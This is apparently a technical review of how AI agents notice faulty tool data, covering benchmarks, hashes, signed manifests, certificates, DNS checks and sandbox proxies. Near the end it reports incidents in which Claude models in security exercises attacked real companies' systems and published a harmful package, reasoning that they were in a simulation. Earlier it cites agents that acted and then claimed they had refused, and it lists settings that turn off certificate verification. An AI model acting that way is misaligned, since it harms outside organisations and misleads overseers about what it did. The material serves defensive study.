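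How often agents noticed an error also depended on its type. They noticed 34% of wrong numbers but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. A number is easy to check against the tool's response, whereas a wrong category may look odd only to someone who knows the context. Although agents noticed wrong numbers more often, they completed only 22% of those tasks.

Zhang and colleagues left out stale values, which an agent can't recognise from the copy alone, so their results don't show how often agents notice stale data. The results may also overstate how often agents notice substituted data, because repeating the request usually returns the same wrong list.

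### Conflicting evidence

When two sources disagree, an agent can see that something is wrong without knowing which to believe. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop in such cases, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but the other has a small change that should make it refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

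In one task, the agent must confirm that a presentation is the approved 2024 draft before writing a briefing from it. In the altered version of the task, the file's metadata gives the year as 2024, but the official register gives 2025.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight categories. On average, the 17 models passed 28% of these pairs. Scores ranged from 15% for GPT-5.1 to 40% for Claude Opus 4.7. The average for broken tools was about 56%.

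The agents usually had the information they needed. In tasks where the problem could only be discovered during the run, 74% of failures came after the agent had received the tool result that revealed it.

Liu and colleagues also compared what agents did with what they told the user. Across all the tasks that called for stopping, the outcomes were:

- In 59.9% of runs, the agent held back and clearly refused or asked for clarification.
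- In 17.8%, it held back but didn't say so clearly.
- In 19.7%, it went ahead without refusing.
- In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed to have refused.

Under this scoring, an agent that goes ahead but warns the user still fails, though many users would accept a briefing that clearly states the conflict over the year. The 28% therefore measures how often agents act correctly when evidence conflicts, and they may notice the conflict more often.

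### Whether warnings and checks help

The evidence is mixed on whether instructions help models notice faulty data. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested models with a deliberately faulty calculator and on planning tasks for simulated robots. The models often accepted wrong outputs when there was no error message. According to Kraishan's summary, a short warning in the prompt improved detection.

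Kraishan tried a similar remedy, adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what it expected. He repeated all the trials of both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 with this line. They treated 59.6% of wrong values as a problem, compared with 60.6% without the line. False alarms and recovery didn't change either.

The warning in ToolMaze went further and also described ways to recover. It helped some models much more than others:

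| Model | Success without a fault | Success with a silent fault, standard prompt | Success with a silent fault, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 71% | 7% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 6% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 57% | 10% | 9% |

These figures are for faults that disappeared after one call. ToolMaze's silent faults can include clearly impossible results, such as a negative stock count. A warning is more likely to help with those than with a wrong number that looks plausible.

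RITE added a separate step in which the agent considered whether each result was trustworthy before using it. With this step, the three models tested noticed more errors and called the original tool again more often. The share of tasks completed rose only modestly, and it did not rise for Claude Opus 4.8.

Agents also have limited scepticism of tool results that contradict their own evidence. *ToolGate* (2026) studied agents that use tools to interpret images. In 309 cases, the agent had the right answer before it received a wrong tool result. It then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). In a separate test, a tool falsely claimed that a visible object was absent. A sceptical prompt only partly restored the agent's belief in what it had seen.

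### Changing the working procedure

In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman had more success by changing how the agent works. Their agents prepared raw data files for analysis, and each agent was supposed to mention in its answer any hazards the files contained, such as incomplete coverage, mixed units and sources that disagreed.

With the basic harness, the agent worked in a loop until it submitted an answer. The new procedure added three stages around this loop:

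1. The model plans the task by listing its goals, the files it will probably need and the topics the answer should cover.
2. The agent does the work as before, with the plan in its prompt. It can depart from the plan if the data contradicts it.
3. A model and an automatic format check review the answer.
4. If the review finds a problem, the harness sends the answer back with corrections or flags the task for a person.

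With this procedure, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated 90% of the scored caveats, up from 74%. Some prompts named the hazard in advance, which made it easier to find. When the prompt gave no hint, the rate rose from 57% to 74%, which better measures what the agent notices unaided.

The average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of that gain to the planning stage and only 6% to the review and retries. Another 48% came from accepting answers in a slightly wrong format, which is unrelated to noticing hazards. The shares total more than 100% because the procedure lowered the scores on some tasks.

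The scorer searched the answers for keywords, so an agent could score high by mentioning a hazard without understanding it. The procedure didn't help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The studies differ in what they asked of the agent and what they counted:

| Study | The agent's task | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Judge a single output | A short warning | Better detection |
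| Kraishan | Complete a task with several steps | A line asking for checks | No change in detection |
| Zhu and colleagues | Complete a task with several steps | A warning and ways to recover | More success, but very uneven |
| Zhang and colleagues | Finish a recorded workflow | A separate step to assess each result | More noticing, little more success |
| Chen and Arifuzzaman | Prepare data files | Planning, review and retries | More stated caveats |

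Both studies used Claude Haiku 4.5, so the choice of model can't explain why Kraishan's extra line failed and the planning procedure worked. One likely reason is that mixed units leave traces in a file that an agent can find, while a single altered number may not.

Planning may also give the agent an expectation to compare the data with. If it has written down that a table should cover ten years, it is more likely to notice that three are missing. A general reminder to check results doesn't provide that expectation. Kraishan suggests that the workload matters too, since the models in the 2024 study judged one output on request, while the models in his study had to spot the fault during a longer task.

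The measures may also explain part of the difference. Chen and Arifuzzaman counted caveats, so their procedure may have led the agent to report hazards it would otherwise have noticed but not mentioned. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time.

Some hazards were much harder to notice than others. With the basic harness, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed only 1 of 19 problems with units, but all 18 cases in which the documented file format didn't match the data.

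Guidance on how to recover can also help an agent after a tool fails. In *Bench2Robust* (2026), structured guidance during the run improved robustness on retail tasks by 16.8 percentage points. Training alone improved it by 6.3 points, and combining the two improved it by 20.7. These figures measure how well the agent recovered, not whether it noticed the fault.

### How old the tested models are

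Models change quickly, and several of these experiments used models that were at least a year old by October 2026:

| Study | Models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, two versions of Qwen3 | 2024–2025 |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | Three, including GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B | 2024–2025 for the two named |
| Chen and Arifuzzaman | Mainly Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 |
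| Liu and colleagues | 17, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 | 2024–2026 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 2026 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 2026 |

Models from 2026 also miss faulty data. Chen and Arifuzzaman note that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, it highlighted the model's improved ability to flag things it was uncertain about. In RITE, Opus 4.8 noticed more wrong values than any other model but still missed two-thirds of them.

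None of these experiments tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model fills routine gaps in a request from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. The claim does not cover gaps in the data a tool returns. Filling those gaps from context could do harm if the missing information is the rest of a truncated list.

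In an update to its alignment section, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions more generally that the absence of failures in the company's tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

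## Hashes, record counts and signed manifests

Models often accept wrong values that look plausible, so it is safer to have ordinary software compare the data with a known fact about the original. That fact can be as simple as the number of rows. A hash digest is the most exact, because it changes if any byte of the data does.

SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is a single word or a whole database. Some inputs must share a digest because there are more possible inputs than digests, but nobody is known to have found such a pair.

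Researchers have found pairs of different files with the same digest for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. An attacker could therefore create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same digest, then swap them after someone has approved the harmless one. *RFC 9530* (Polli and Pardue), the internet standard for sending digests with web content, allows both functions for detecting accidental corruption but forbids them where an attacker may be involved.

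### What a matching digest shows

To check a file, a program computes its digest and compares it with an expected digest. The argument that a match means the agent has the right data rests on three premises:

1. The expected digest is authentic, which means that it comes from the data's publisher.
2. The expected digest belongs to the version the agent wants.
3. The program checks the same bytes that the agent goes on to use.

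If the expected digest isn't authentic, it may come from whoever supplied the wrong data. An attacker who replaces a file on a download page can also replace the digest printed next to it. The same problem can occur without an attacker, since a test server that publishes digests will publish the correct digest of its own test data.

An authentic digest can belong to an outdated version of the data. Suppose a cache stores a retailer's product list and its digest on Monday, and the retailer adds recalls on Tuesday. On Wednesday the cache serves Monday's list with Monday's digest. The two match, so the stale list passes the check.

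The bytes checked can also differ from the bytes the agent uses. A harness can download all 10,000 rows, confirm the digest and then cut the list to 1,000 rows before the model reads it. The log will show a successful check, although the model never received 90% of the list. If a program checks a file on disk and opens it again later, someone may have replaced the file in the meantime. The program can avoid this by reading the file into memory once, then checking and using that copy.

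Even when all three premises hold, the data may be wrong at the source. An outdated wiki page passes the check because the agent has an exact copy of it.

### A digest check on the three faulty lists

Suppose the retailer publishes the digest of its current list on a separate site, and the harness fetches that digest just before each check. The table compares this with a digest that the harness finds stored beside the copy:

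| What the agent receives | Digest obtained separately | Digest stored beside the copy |
|---|---|---|
| The current list | Matches | Matches |
| An old copy | Doesn't match | Matches |
| The first 1,000 rows | Doesn't match | Depends on when it was computed |
| A test server's list | Doesn't match | Matches |

If the transfer broke off after 1,000 of the 10,000 rows, the fragment won't match a digest that the retailer's server computed from all the rows, but it will match one that the cache computed from the rows that arrived.

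The separate digest has to be up to date. If the harness saved it when the list had 9,700 rows, the check will accept the old copy and reject the current list. The digest also has to come from a source that the same fault won't affect. If a DNS fault sends requests for both sites to test servers, the harness may compare the test list with the test list's own digest.

A hash mismatch doesn't show which fault occurred or whether any fault affects the answer. For example, sorting the rows differently changes the digest but not the number of recalls. The harness should still stop and report an error so that a real fault doesn't go unnoticed.

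### Digests in web responses

A server can send a digest with the data in one of two response headers. Content-Digest covers the bytes in the response. Repr-Digest covers the full representation, which is the whole document in the form the server sends it, even if the response carries only part of it.

In an example from Polli and Pardue, a file consists of the text `{"hello": "world"}` and a line break, 19 bytes in all. A client requests only the last nine bytes and receives `"world"}` and the line break. The Content-Digest covers those nine bytes and begins with "jjcgBDWN". The Repr-Digest covers all 19 bytes and begins with "RK/0qy18", just as it would if the server had sent the whole file. A client that downloads a large file in pieces can therefore check each piece with Content-Digest and the reassembled file with Repr-Digest.

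Whether these headers expose missing rows in the product list depends on how the rows went missing:

| What happens | Content-Digest | Repr-Digest |
|---|---|---|
| The client requests part of the file and receives it | Matches | Matches only after the client has joined all the parts |
| The transfer breaks off early | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |
| The service sends page 1 of 10 | Matches | Matches |

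Neither header exposes the missing pages, because the server treats page 1 as a complete document. Polli and Pardue also show a "not found" response whose Repr-Digest covers the error text, so a login page sent in place of the list could have a matching digest too.

Repr-Digest can help detect stale copies. A client can send a HEAD request, which asks for the headers without the data, and compare the digest in the reply with that of its saved copy. Both digests must be computed on the same encoding, since compressing a file changes its digest and changing the compression level can too. If a cache answers the request, the digest may be as old as the copy.

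These headers are optional, and a server may ignore a client's request for them. Anyone who can alter a response in transit can also remove the digest or compute a new one for the altered data, so protection against attackers also requires encryption or a signature. But encryption protects only one connection at a time, and a response may pass through several proxies and caches. A digest from the original server can reveal accidental damage at any of them.

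A server can also send the digest after the data, which lets it compute the digest while it sends. The harness then has to hold all the data until it has checked the digest, or the agent may act on unchecked data.

### Hashes in lock files

Programmers rely on digests when they install packages, the ready-made software that their own programs need. The package manager npm records each package's version, source address and SHA-512 or SHA-1 digest in a lock file, according to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation. When npm installs the package again, it computes the digest of the new download and stops with an error if that digest doesn't match the recorded one.

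If the lock file gives the address of npm's public registry, npm interprets it as "the currently configured registry", which may be a company's own server. npm accepts the package from either place as long as its hash matches the digest in the lock file.

A lock file can't show whether the first download was correct. If npm recorded the digest of a wrong package, it will keep accepting that package and reject the right one. The lock file also can't show whether the package is current, because npm treats the version in the file as the one to install. Keeping a fixed version suits software, where an unexpected change can break a program. An agent could use the same method for data that should never change, such as the results of the 2010 census, but it would reject every update to the retailer's list.

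### Signed manifests

A manifest is a list of files with their hashes. If the publisher signs it, a client that already has the publisher's public key can verify where the hashes came from. But the signature on an old manifest remains valid, so a cache can serve an old file together with its old manifest. The manifest also needs a version number and an expiry date so that the client can detect this.

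The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for secure software updates that includes both. Its development began in 2009 and built on work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Update Framework's *Security* describes two ways of keeping a client on old files:

- In a rollback attack, the client receives files older than those it has already seen.
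- In a freeze attack, the client keeps receiving files it has already seen, so it never learns about newer ones.

An ordinary cache can have either effect without an attacker.

TUF divides the manifest into four signed files, each with its own version number and expiry date:

| File | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys that the client should trust for the other files |
| Timestamp | The version and digest of the current snapshot file |
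| Snapshot | The version of every targets file |
| Targets | The length and digest of each file that clients can download |

The client works through them in order:

1. It starts from a root file that came with the software, and moves to the latest root file one version at a time. Both the old and the new keys must have signed each new version.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, version number and expiry date.
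3. It downloads the snapshot file, compares it with the version and digest in the timestamp file, and checks its signature and expiry date. It also checks that no targets file has gone back to an earlier version.
4. It checks the targets file against the snapshot file, along with its signature and expiry date.
5. It downloads the file it wants and compares the digest with the one in the targets file.

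Signed manifests can be trusted only if the root file is authentic. *Updater*, the documentation for The Update Framework's Python client, tells developers to supply this file explicitly and to use a cached one only by deliberate choice.

The snapshot file also prevents mixtures of old and new files. Without it, a client could receive Monday's product list with Friday's price list, each correctly signed, although the publisher never offered the two together.

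Suppose the retailer uses this system. Version 41 of its manifest describes the list with 9,700 rows, and version 42 describes the current one. A cache serves the old list with all the files of version 41. Whether the agent detects this depends on what it has seen before:

| Latest version the agent has seen | Digest alone | Version number | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | Misses the fault | Exposes it | Exposes it once version 41 expires |
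| 41 | Misses the fault | Misses it | Exposes it once version 41 expires |
| None | Misses the fault | Misses it | Exposes it once version 41 expires |

In TUF, receiving the same version again causes no error. An agent that starts each task in a fresh environment has no earlier version to compare against, so only the expiry date protects it from stale data unless the harness saves the version number between tasks.

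The expiry date limits how long the agent can accept the old version. If the retailer signs a timestamp file that is valid for 24 hours and publishes version 42 a minute later, the agent may accept the old list for almost another day. If the file is valid for one hour, the delay is under an hour, but clients will reject correct data if the signing process fails for longer than that. An automated process signs the timestamp file, so the publisher can renew it often while keeping the more important keys offline.

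*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular renewals "heartbeats". It describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF and the threat they address as fairly narrow. That objection is reasonable if only attackers withhold updates, but an agent that reads data through ordinary caches will encounter old copies much more often.

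The checks can also cause failures. According to Release Alert's *CVE-2025-2888*, a TUF client called tough wrongly kept a timestamp file in its cache during a rollback, which could block the next update until someone cleared the cache. This failure was at least easy to notice.

A valid manifest shows that the agent has the latest version the publisher has signed, but that version may still be out of date, because an automated process can keep renewing the signature on a list that nobody has updated for a year.

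### Data without a published digest

Search services and databases rarely publish digests of their results, because every query can produce a different one. Weaker checks are still possible:

- A record count is the number of records that the source reports, which the harness compares with the number it received.
- A control total is the sum of a column, such as all prices, which the source and the harness compute separately.
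- An end marker is a final line that shows where the data ends.
- A probe is a search for a record that should be in the data.

The table applies them to the three faulty lists, assuming that the retailer adds new products at the end and that the count and total come from the current list:

| Check | Old copy | First 1,000 rows | Test server's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record count | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault | Misses it |
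| Sum of all prices | Very likely exposes it | Very likely exposes it | Exposes it if the test prices differ |
| End marker | Misses it | Exposes the fault | Misses it |
| Probe for the newest product | Exposes the fault | Exposes the fault | Exposes it if the test list lacks the product |

Each check misses some errors. A record count stays the same if the retailer removes one product and adds another. Errors can cancel out in a control total, for example if one price is 5 too high and another is 5 too low. An end marker shows only that the end arrived, so it is still present when a harness removes the middle of a long result. The empty last chunk of a web transfer is also an end marker, and it can't show whether the server left out records.

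### How many probes are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the records is missing at random. A probe then finds its record with probability 1 − f. If the probes are independent, all k of them find their records, and so miss the fault, with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of detecting the fault is therefore

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 10% of the records are missing, 22 probes give 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. To reach a chosen probability p, the harness needs ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − f) probes, rounded up:

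| Share of records missing | Probes for a 90% chance | Probes for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |

The formula also works when the missing records are all in one place, provided the harness picks its probes at random from the whole list. It fails if neither the missing records nor the probes are random. For example, an engineer who picks 22 familiar products may choose old ones near the top of the list, and all of them will still be there if the list is cut off at row 1,000.

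Checking for the last record detects a truncated tail more reliably than checking random records. It works even if only one row is cut, whereas 22 random probes would detect the loss of one row in 10,000 only about 0.2% of the time. However, the harness needs the identity of the current last record, because checking for yesterday's would miss a cut that removes only today's additions. The method is also poor at finding random gaps. If 10% of the records are missing at random, it detects the problem only 10% of the time.

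Probes for stale and substituted data should likewise target records that the fault would change. The old copy has 1,100 of the 1,200 recalls, so if the retailer has withdrawn none, looking up a random recall reveals that the copy is old only 8% of the time, while looking up the newest one always does. Looking up almost any known recall would reveal that the test server's list had been substituted.

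### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, England's health authorities lost thousands of positive COVID-19 tests from their records, an error that a simple record count could have exposed. No AI agent was involved; an automated process moved the results from laboratories to the data systems of Public Health England (PHE), the national health agency. In *Coronavirus update on testing and treatments*, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, told Parliament that 15,841 positive results were missing from the daily figures. *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* dates the missing cases to between 25 September and 2 October.

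People who had tested positive received their results as usual, but their cases did not reach the contact tracing system, whose staff warned people who had been near an infected person. After PHE found the fault on a Friday night, the tracers worked 6,500 extra hours over the weekend. Hancock reported that they had contacted 51% of the missing cases by the morning of his statement.

The published figures looked plausible. According to the Strathspey Herald's *Failure to record thousands of confirmed Covid-19 cases branded shambolic*, the official total for 2 October was 6,968 new cases, which left out another 4,786, or 41% of the full total of 11,754. Looking up five cases picked at random from the full total would have had a 93% chance of exposing the gap.

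Hancock attributed the loss to a failure in the automated transfer of files. According to a news report archived by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, PHE had chosen an old Excel file format that holds only about 65,000 rows, and because each test took up several rows, each file had room for about 1,400 cases. The government later denied that the old format was to blame. Whatever the cause, PHE could have detected the loss on the first day by comparing the number of cases the laboratories sent with the number its system had loaded.

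A smaller loss at the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which took over PHE's work on infectious diseases, went uncorrected for longer. In January 2025, the agency added about 600 cases that were missing from its figures for May to December 2024. UKHSA's *Retrospective COVID-19 cases added* (2025) attributes the loss to an automated data transfer that failed after a network outage. The loss averaged two or three cases a day, which would be hard to notice in a daily total, but comparing record counts would reveal even one missing case.

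## Certificates and DNS checks: who answered

A digest check needs a reference value from the publisher, and many sources don't provide one, but certificate verification is available for almost every web request. It checks whether the server that answered holds a valid certificate for the domain name the agent requested. It doesn't check the data itself.

### The four steps of verification

The harness opens an encrypted connection with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. The server sends its certificate, and the harness checks four things:

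1. The signatures lead to a trusted authority. The harness has a trust list of "root" authorities, usually supplied with the operating system or programming language. A root normally signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, which signs the website's certificate. The harness checks each signature in this chain.
2. The current time falls between the start and end dates of each certificate in the chain.
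3. The certificate covers the requested name. A wildcard entry such as "*.shop.example" covers every name one level below "shop.example".
4. The server holds the matching private key. It signs a record of the messages exchanged so far, and the harness verifies this signature with the public key in the certificate. Certificates are public, so without this step anyone could present a copy of someone else's.

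If any check fails, the harness should end the connection and report an error.

### What a valid certificate proves

A successful certificate check proves that the server holds a private key that a trusted authority has linked to the requested name. Before issuing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the name, usually with an automated test that asks the applicant to publish a random value in a DNS record or at a web address under that name.

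An attacker who controls a domain's DNS records can also get a valid certificate for it, because the authority looks up the random value through the same records the attacker has changed.

The authority also doesn't check whether the name belongs to the party the agent means to reach. A wildcard certificate can cover the retailer's test server as well as its real one. Even a properly verified connection can deliver an old copy of the recall list or only its first 1,000 rows. TLS helps a little with truncation, because each side should send a protected closing message when it has finished. If that message is missing, the transfer may have been cut off, but many programs ignore its absence.

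After a redirect, the harness checks the new server's certificate against the new name, so a redirect to an unrelated domain passes if that domain has a valid certificate. To detect the change, the harness has to compare the final address with the one it requested.

A certificate can also remain valid for some time after its holder sells or otherwise loses control of the domain. Certificate authorities can revoke certificates, but not every program checks for revocation.

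Two further measures can expose certificates that are valid but wrong:

- With pinning, the harness stores the expected public key of an important server and rejects any other. This catches an attacker with a new certificate, but it also blocks the real server if the owner changes the key without warning. It misses a test server that shares the real server's key.
- Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs in which authorities record the certificates they issue. An owner who watches the logs can discover a certificate that someone else obtained, although perhaps only after an agent has read the false data.

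Verification happens during the connection, so someone who reads the agent's log later can't repeat it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof, which outsiders could check, that the data came from a valid TLS session with a named server and that the agent's program processed it correctly. Such a proof has to rule out forgery by the agent's operator, since both ends of a TLS connection hold the session keys and either could encrypt invented data. It would also have the same limit as the certificate, because it identifies a server by name.

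### Checks on the DNS answer

With DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC), a domain's owner signs its DNS records, and the level above, such as ".com", publishes a signed digest of the owner's key. The root of the DNS does the same for ".com", and the resolver already has the root's key. If someone alters an answer in transit, the signature no longer matches and the lookup fails.

DNSSEC can also prove that a name doesn't exist. A resolver that returns an advert server's address for a misspelt domain can't supply a valid signature for that address.

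The protection has several gaps:

- Many owners don't sign their domains.
- The resolver usually checks the signatures and tells the harness only that they were valid. If the resolver itself is the problem, the harness has to check them.
- Signatures have expiry dates, but until then an old answer still passes, even if it leads to a server the owner has since replaced.
- If an attacker changes a record through the owner's account, the owner's DNS provider may sign the false record automatically.

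A harness can also send the same DNS query to several resolvers. Suppose the company's resolver returns 10.0.4.7 for the recall list, while a public resolver returns 203.0.113.20. Addresses beginning with "10." exist only on private networks, so the agent is about to read from an internal machine. Comparing the two answers would have exposed the test server that the certificate check missed.

Different answers from DNS resolvers are often harmless. Large websites send visitors to nearby servers, and after a site moves, some resolvers keep the old address until its TTL expires. Agreement between resolvers is also weak evidence that an answer is genuine, because they all eventually pick up a record that an attacker has changed at the source. A network that intercepts every unencrypted DNS query can also answer for all the resolvers.

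| What happened | Certificate | DNSSEC | Comparing resolvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker forged an answer in transit | Exposes it | Exposes it if the owner signs the domain | Usually exposes it |
| The company's resolver chose a test server with a valid certificate | Misses it | Can expose it if the harness checks the public signatures | Exposes it |
| A stranger took over an abandoned cloud server | Misses it if the stranger obtained a certificate | Misses it | Misses it |
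| An attacker changed the records through the owner's account | Misses it if the attacker obtained a certificate | Usually misses it | Misses it once old answers expire |
| The model invented the domain and someone registered it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

When a lookup fails or returns an unusual answer, the resolver can explain why with an extended DNS error code. RFC 8914, the internet standard for these codes, includes several that distinguish the faults an agent may encounter:

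| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stale Answer | The resolver couldn't get a current answer in time and returned an expired one |
| 4 | Forged Answer | The resolver replaced the answer for policy reasons |
| 6 | DNSSEC Bogus | The signatures didn't pass the check |
| 15 | Blocked | The resolver's operator blocks the domain |
| 16 | Censored | An outside body required the operator to block it |
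| 17 | Filtered | The customer asked for the block |

The codes could prevent an agent from mistaking a blocked site for a missing one. But resolvers don't have to send them, and the ordinary lookup functions in most programming languages don't pass them on. Anyone who can alter an unprotected reply can also remove or invent a code, so the standard allows their use only for diagnosis. A company that deliberately configures its resolver to send the agent to a test server has no reason to make the resolver report an error.

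### Inspecting proxies in agent sandboxes

Agents often run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. Some sandboxes send all web traffic through an inspecting proxy, which decrypts it, looks for leaked secrets or forbidden sites, and encrypts it again. This creates two encrypted connections, one from the sandbox to the proxy and one from the proxy to the website.

The proxy doesn't have the website's private key, so it creates its own certificate for the requested name and signs it with a private certificate authority. The sandbox accepts this certificate if an administrator has added that authority to the sandbox's trust list. Verification inside the sandbox then shows only that the proxy answered. The proxy must check the website's certificate itself to confirm that the right website answered.

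*Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) describes a test that a harness could borrow. The software tries to load pages from sites with deliberately faulty certificates, such as an expired one, which a secure browser should refuse. If a page loads, the browser may be too lenient or may trust a malicious certificate authority. The researchers warn that a page can also load because an inspecting proxy has replaced the faulty certificate with a valid one. That result would be useful to a harness because it would show that the proxy is passing on data from servers it should have refused.

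### When an agent turns verification off

Programs in the same sandbox may use different trust lists. An administrator can add the proxy's authority to the operating system's list while a Python program continues to use the list that came with its own software. The agent's browser then works, but its Python script stops with a certificate error. The correct repair is to add the authority to the script's list. A quicker one is to turn verification off:

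| Program | Adds an authority | Turns verification off |
|---|---|---|
| curl | `--cacert` | `-k` |
| Python's requests library | `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` | `verify=False` |
| Node.js | `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS` | `NODE_TLS_REJECT_UNAUTHORIZED=0` |
| Git | `http.sslCAInfo` | `http.sslVerify=false` |

Both repairs remove the error, and the data that arrives may be identical. But with verification off, the connection is still encrypted, yet the script no longer checks which server it has reached. If DNS later sends the request to a test server without a valid certificate, the script will accept that server's list with status 200 and raise no certificate error. The agent may leave the setting in code that runs for years.

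Some code appears to verify certificates but does only part of the work. *Okara* (2026), a study of Android apps, sorts such errors into categories. Each leaves room for a different false certificate:

| What the code does | What it would accept |
|---|---|
| Contains an empty check | Any certificate |
| Checks only the dates | A home-made certificate with current dates |
| Checks only that a certificate is present | Any certificate |
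| Checks only the name of the holder | A home-made certificate with the right name |
| Checks a signature but not the full chain | A certificate from an authority the attacker invented |
| Runs a check but ignores the error | Any certificate |

The categories describe apps, not code written by AI agents. There don't seem to be any published measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how often coding agents turn verification off. A harness can search an agent's commands and code for the settings above, but code that only partly checks certificates is harder to find. The harness can also test how the code behaves by having it connect to a site whose certificate is known to be faulty.

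### A real company with the fictional target's name

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find hidden information in a fictional company's systems. Their prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet accessible. The models mistook real systems for parts of the exercise.

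In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's domain. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach its goal on the intended target, found the real company's website and attacked it in four runs. A certificate check would not have revealed the mistake, because the real company controlled its domain and a valid certificate would only have confirmed that the model had reached the site it requested.

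The model's false belief was that it had permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that researchers paused one run at various points and questioned the model. It said 89% of the time that the company was real, but also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When they asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no permission.

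The researchers also restarted the run from recorded points, each time changing what the model had just read:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which the model engaged with the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the domain belonged to an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

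Of these, the registration record is most like a certificate, because it is evidence of who is behind a domain, but it made almost no difference. The notice about access helped much more, and most of the remaining activity in that condition was read-only. To prevent this error, a harness needs a list of permitted servers, which it can enforce before any connection begins.

### Certificates that looked unfamiliar

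In a second exercise, Claude Mythos 5 considered publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable if the internet was real. According to Anthropic, it then decided that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities, which were genuine, and because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. It published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it.

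Anthropic later questioned a copy of the model at this point in the run. The model estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, citing a "fake certificate chain" and a simulated clock. It had considered that an inspecting proxy might explain the certificates but gave this little weight. When asked why it was continuing despite the 5% estimate, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

Recognising an authority's name doesn't verify its signature. A model that looks at an issuer's name can only judge whether it resembles the names in its training data. Verification software checks whether the signatures lead to a key on a trust list, which browser and operating system makers update as they add and remove authorities, so the result doesn't depend on whether the software has encountered the authority before.

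Issuer names change often. For the domain pytho.io, Cloudflare Radar, a service that publishes internet data, lists certificates from issuers called YR1, YR2 and R13, which all belong to Let's Encrypt, a widely used free certificate authority. A model may not recognize an issuer name introduced after its training data ended.

An unfamiliar name is therefore weak evidence of a simulation. Suppose a model considers a simulation and the real internet equally likely. It doesn't recognise 60% of genuine issuers, and it would never recognise one in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, an unfamiliar issuer raises the probability of a simulation to only

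0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%

The year 2026 should not raise the probability that the environment is a simulation, because every correct clock on the real internet showed 2026, while a simulation could have shown any year. In Anthropic's later tests, a model made the same mistake of treating the year as evidence of a simulation when it argued that certificates on the real internet would have dates in 2025.

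### The right fingerprint and the wrong conclusion

In the third exercise, an internal research model lost its intended target when the test system shut the target down on schedule. The model then used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet it could reach was real. It compared the fingerprint, or digest, of a certificate authority in its trust list with the genuine published one, and they matched exactly. It still concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet set in the future.

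The match alone didn't rule out a replica, because anyone can copy an authority's public certificate into one. But a replica can't sign new certificates as the authority without the authority's private key, and it can't use a real website's certificate without that website's private key. A stronger test would connect to a well-known site and verify its certificate with only the genuine authority on the trust list. A replica could pass only with a stolen key or through a mistake by the authority, provided that whoever controls the sandbox hasn't altered the verification program.

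More evidence might not have been enough. Anthropic showed the items from this investigation one at a time to a separate copy of the model, which judged 66% of them to be signs of the real internet. During the run, the model had described only 31% that way. For Mythos 5, 79% of tool results were judged real in isolation but only about 1% during the run. The models could apparently interpret the evidence but did so differently once they had a task to continue.

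### What corrected the false beliefs

The research model eventually recognised the name of a real company, said it was outside the exercise and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of attempts. That rate fell to zero when the company name was fictional and rose to 100% when the model's own reasoning stated that the company was real.

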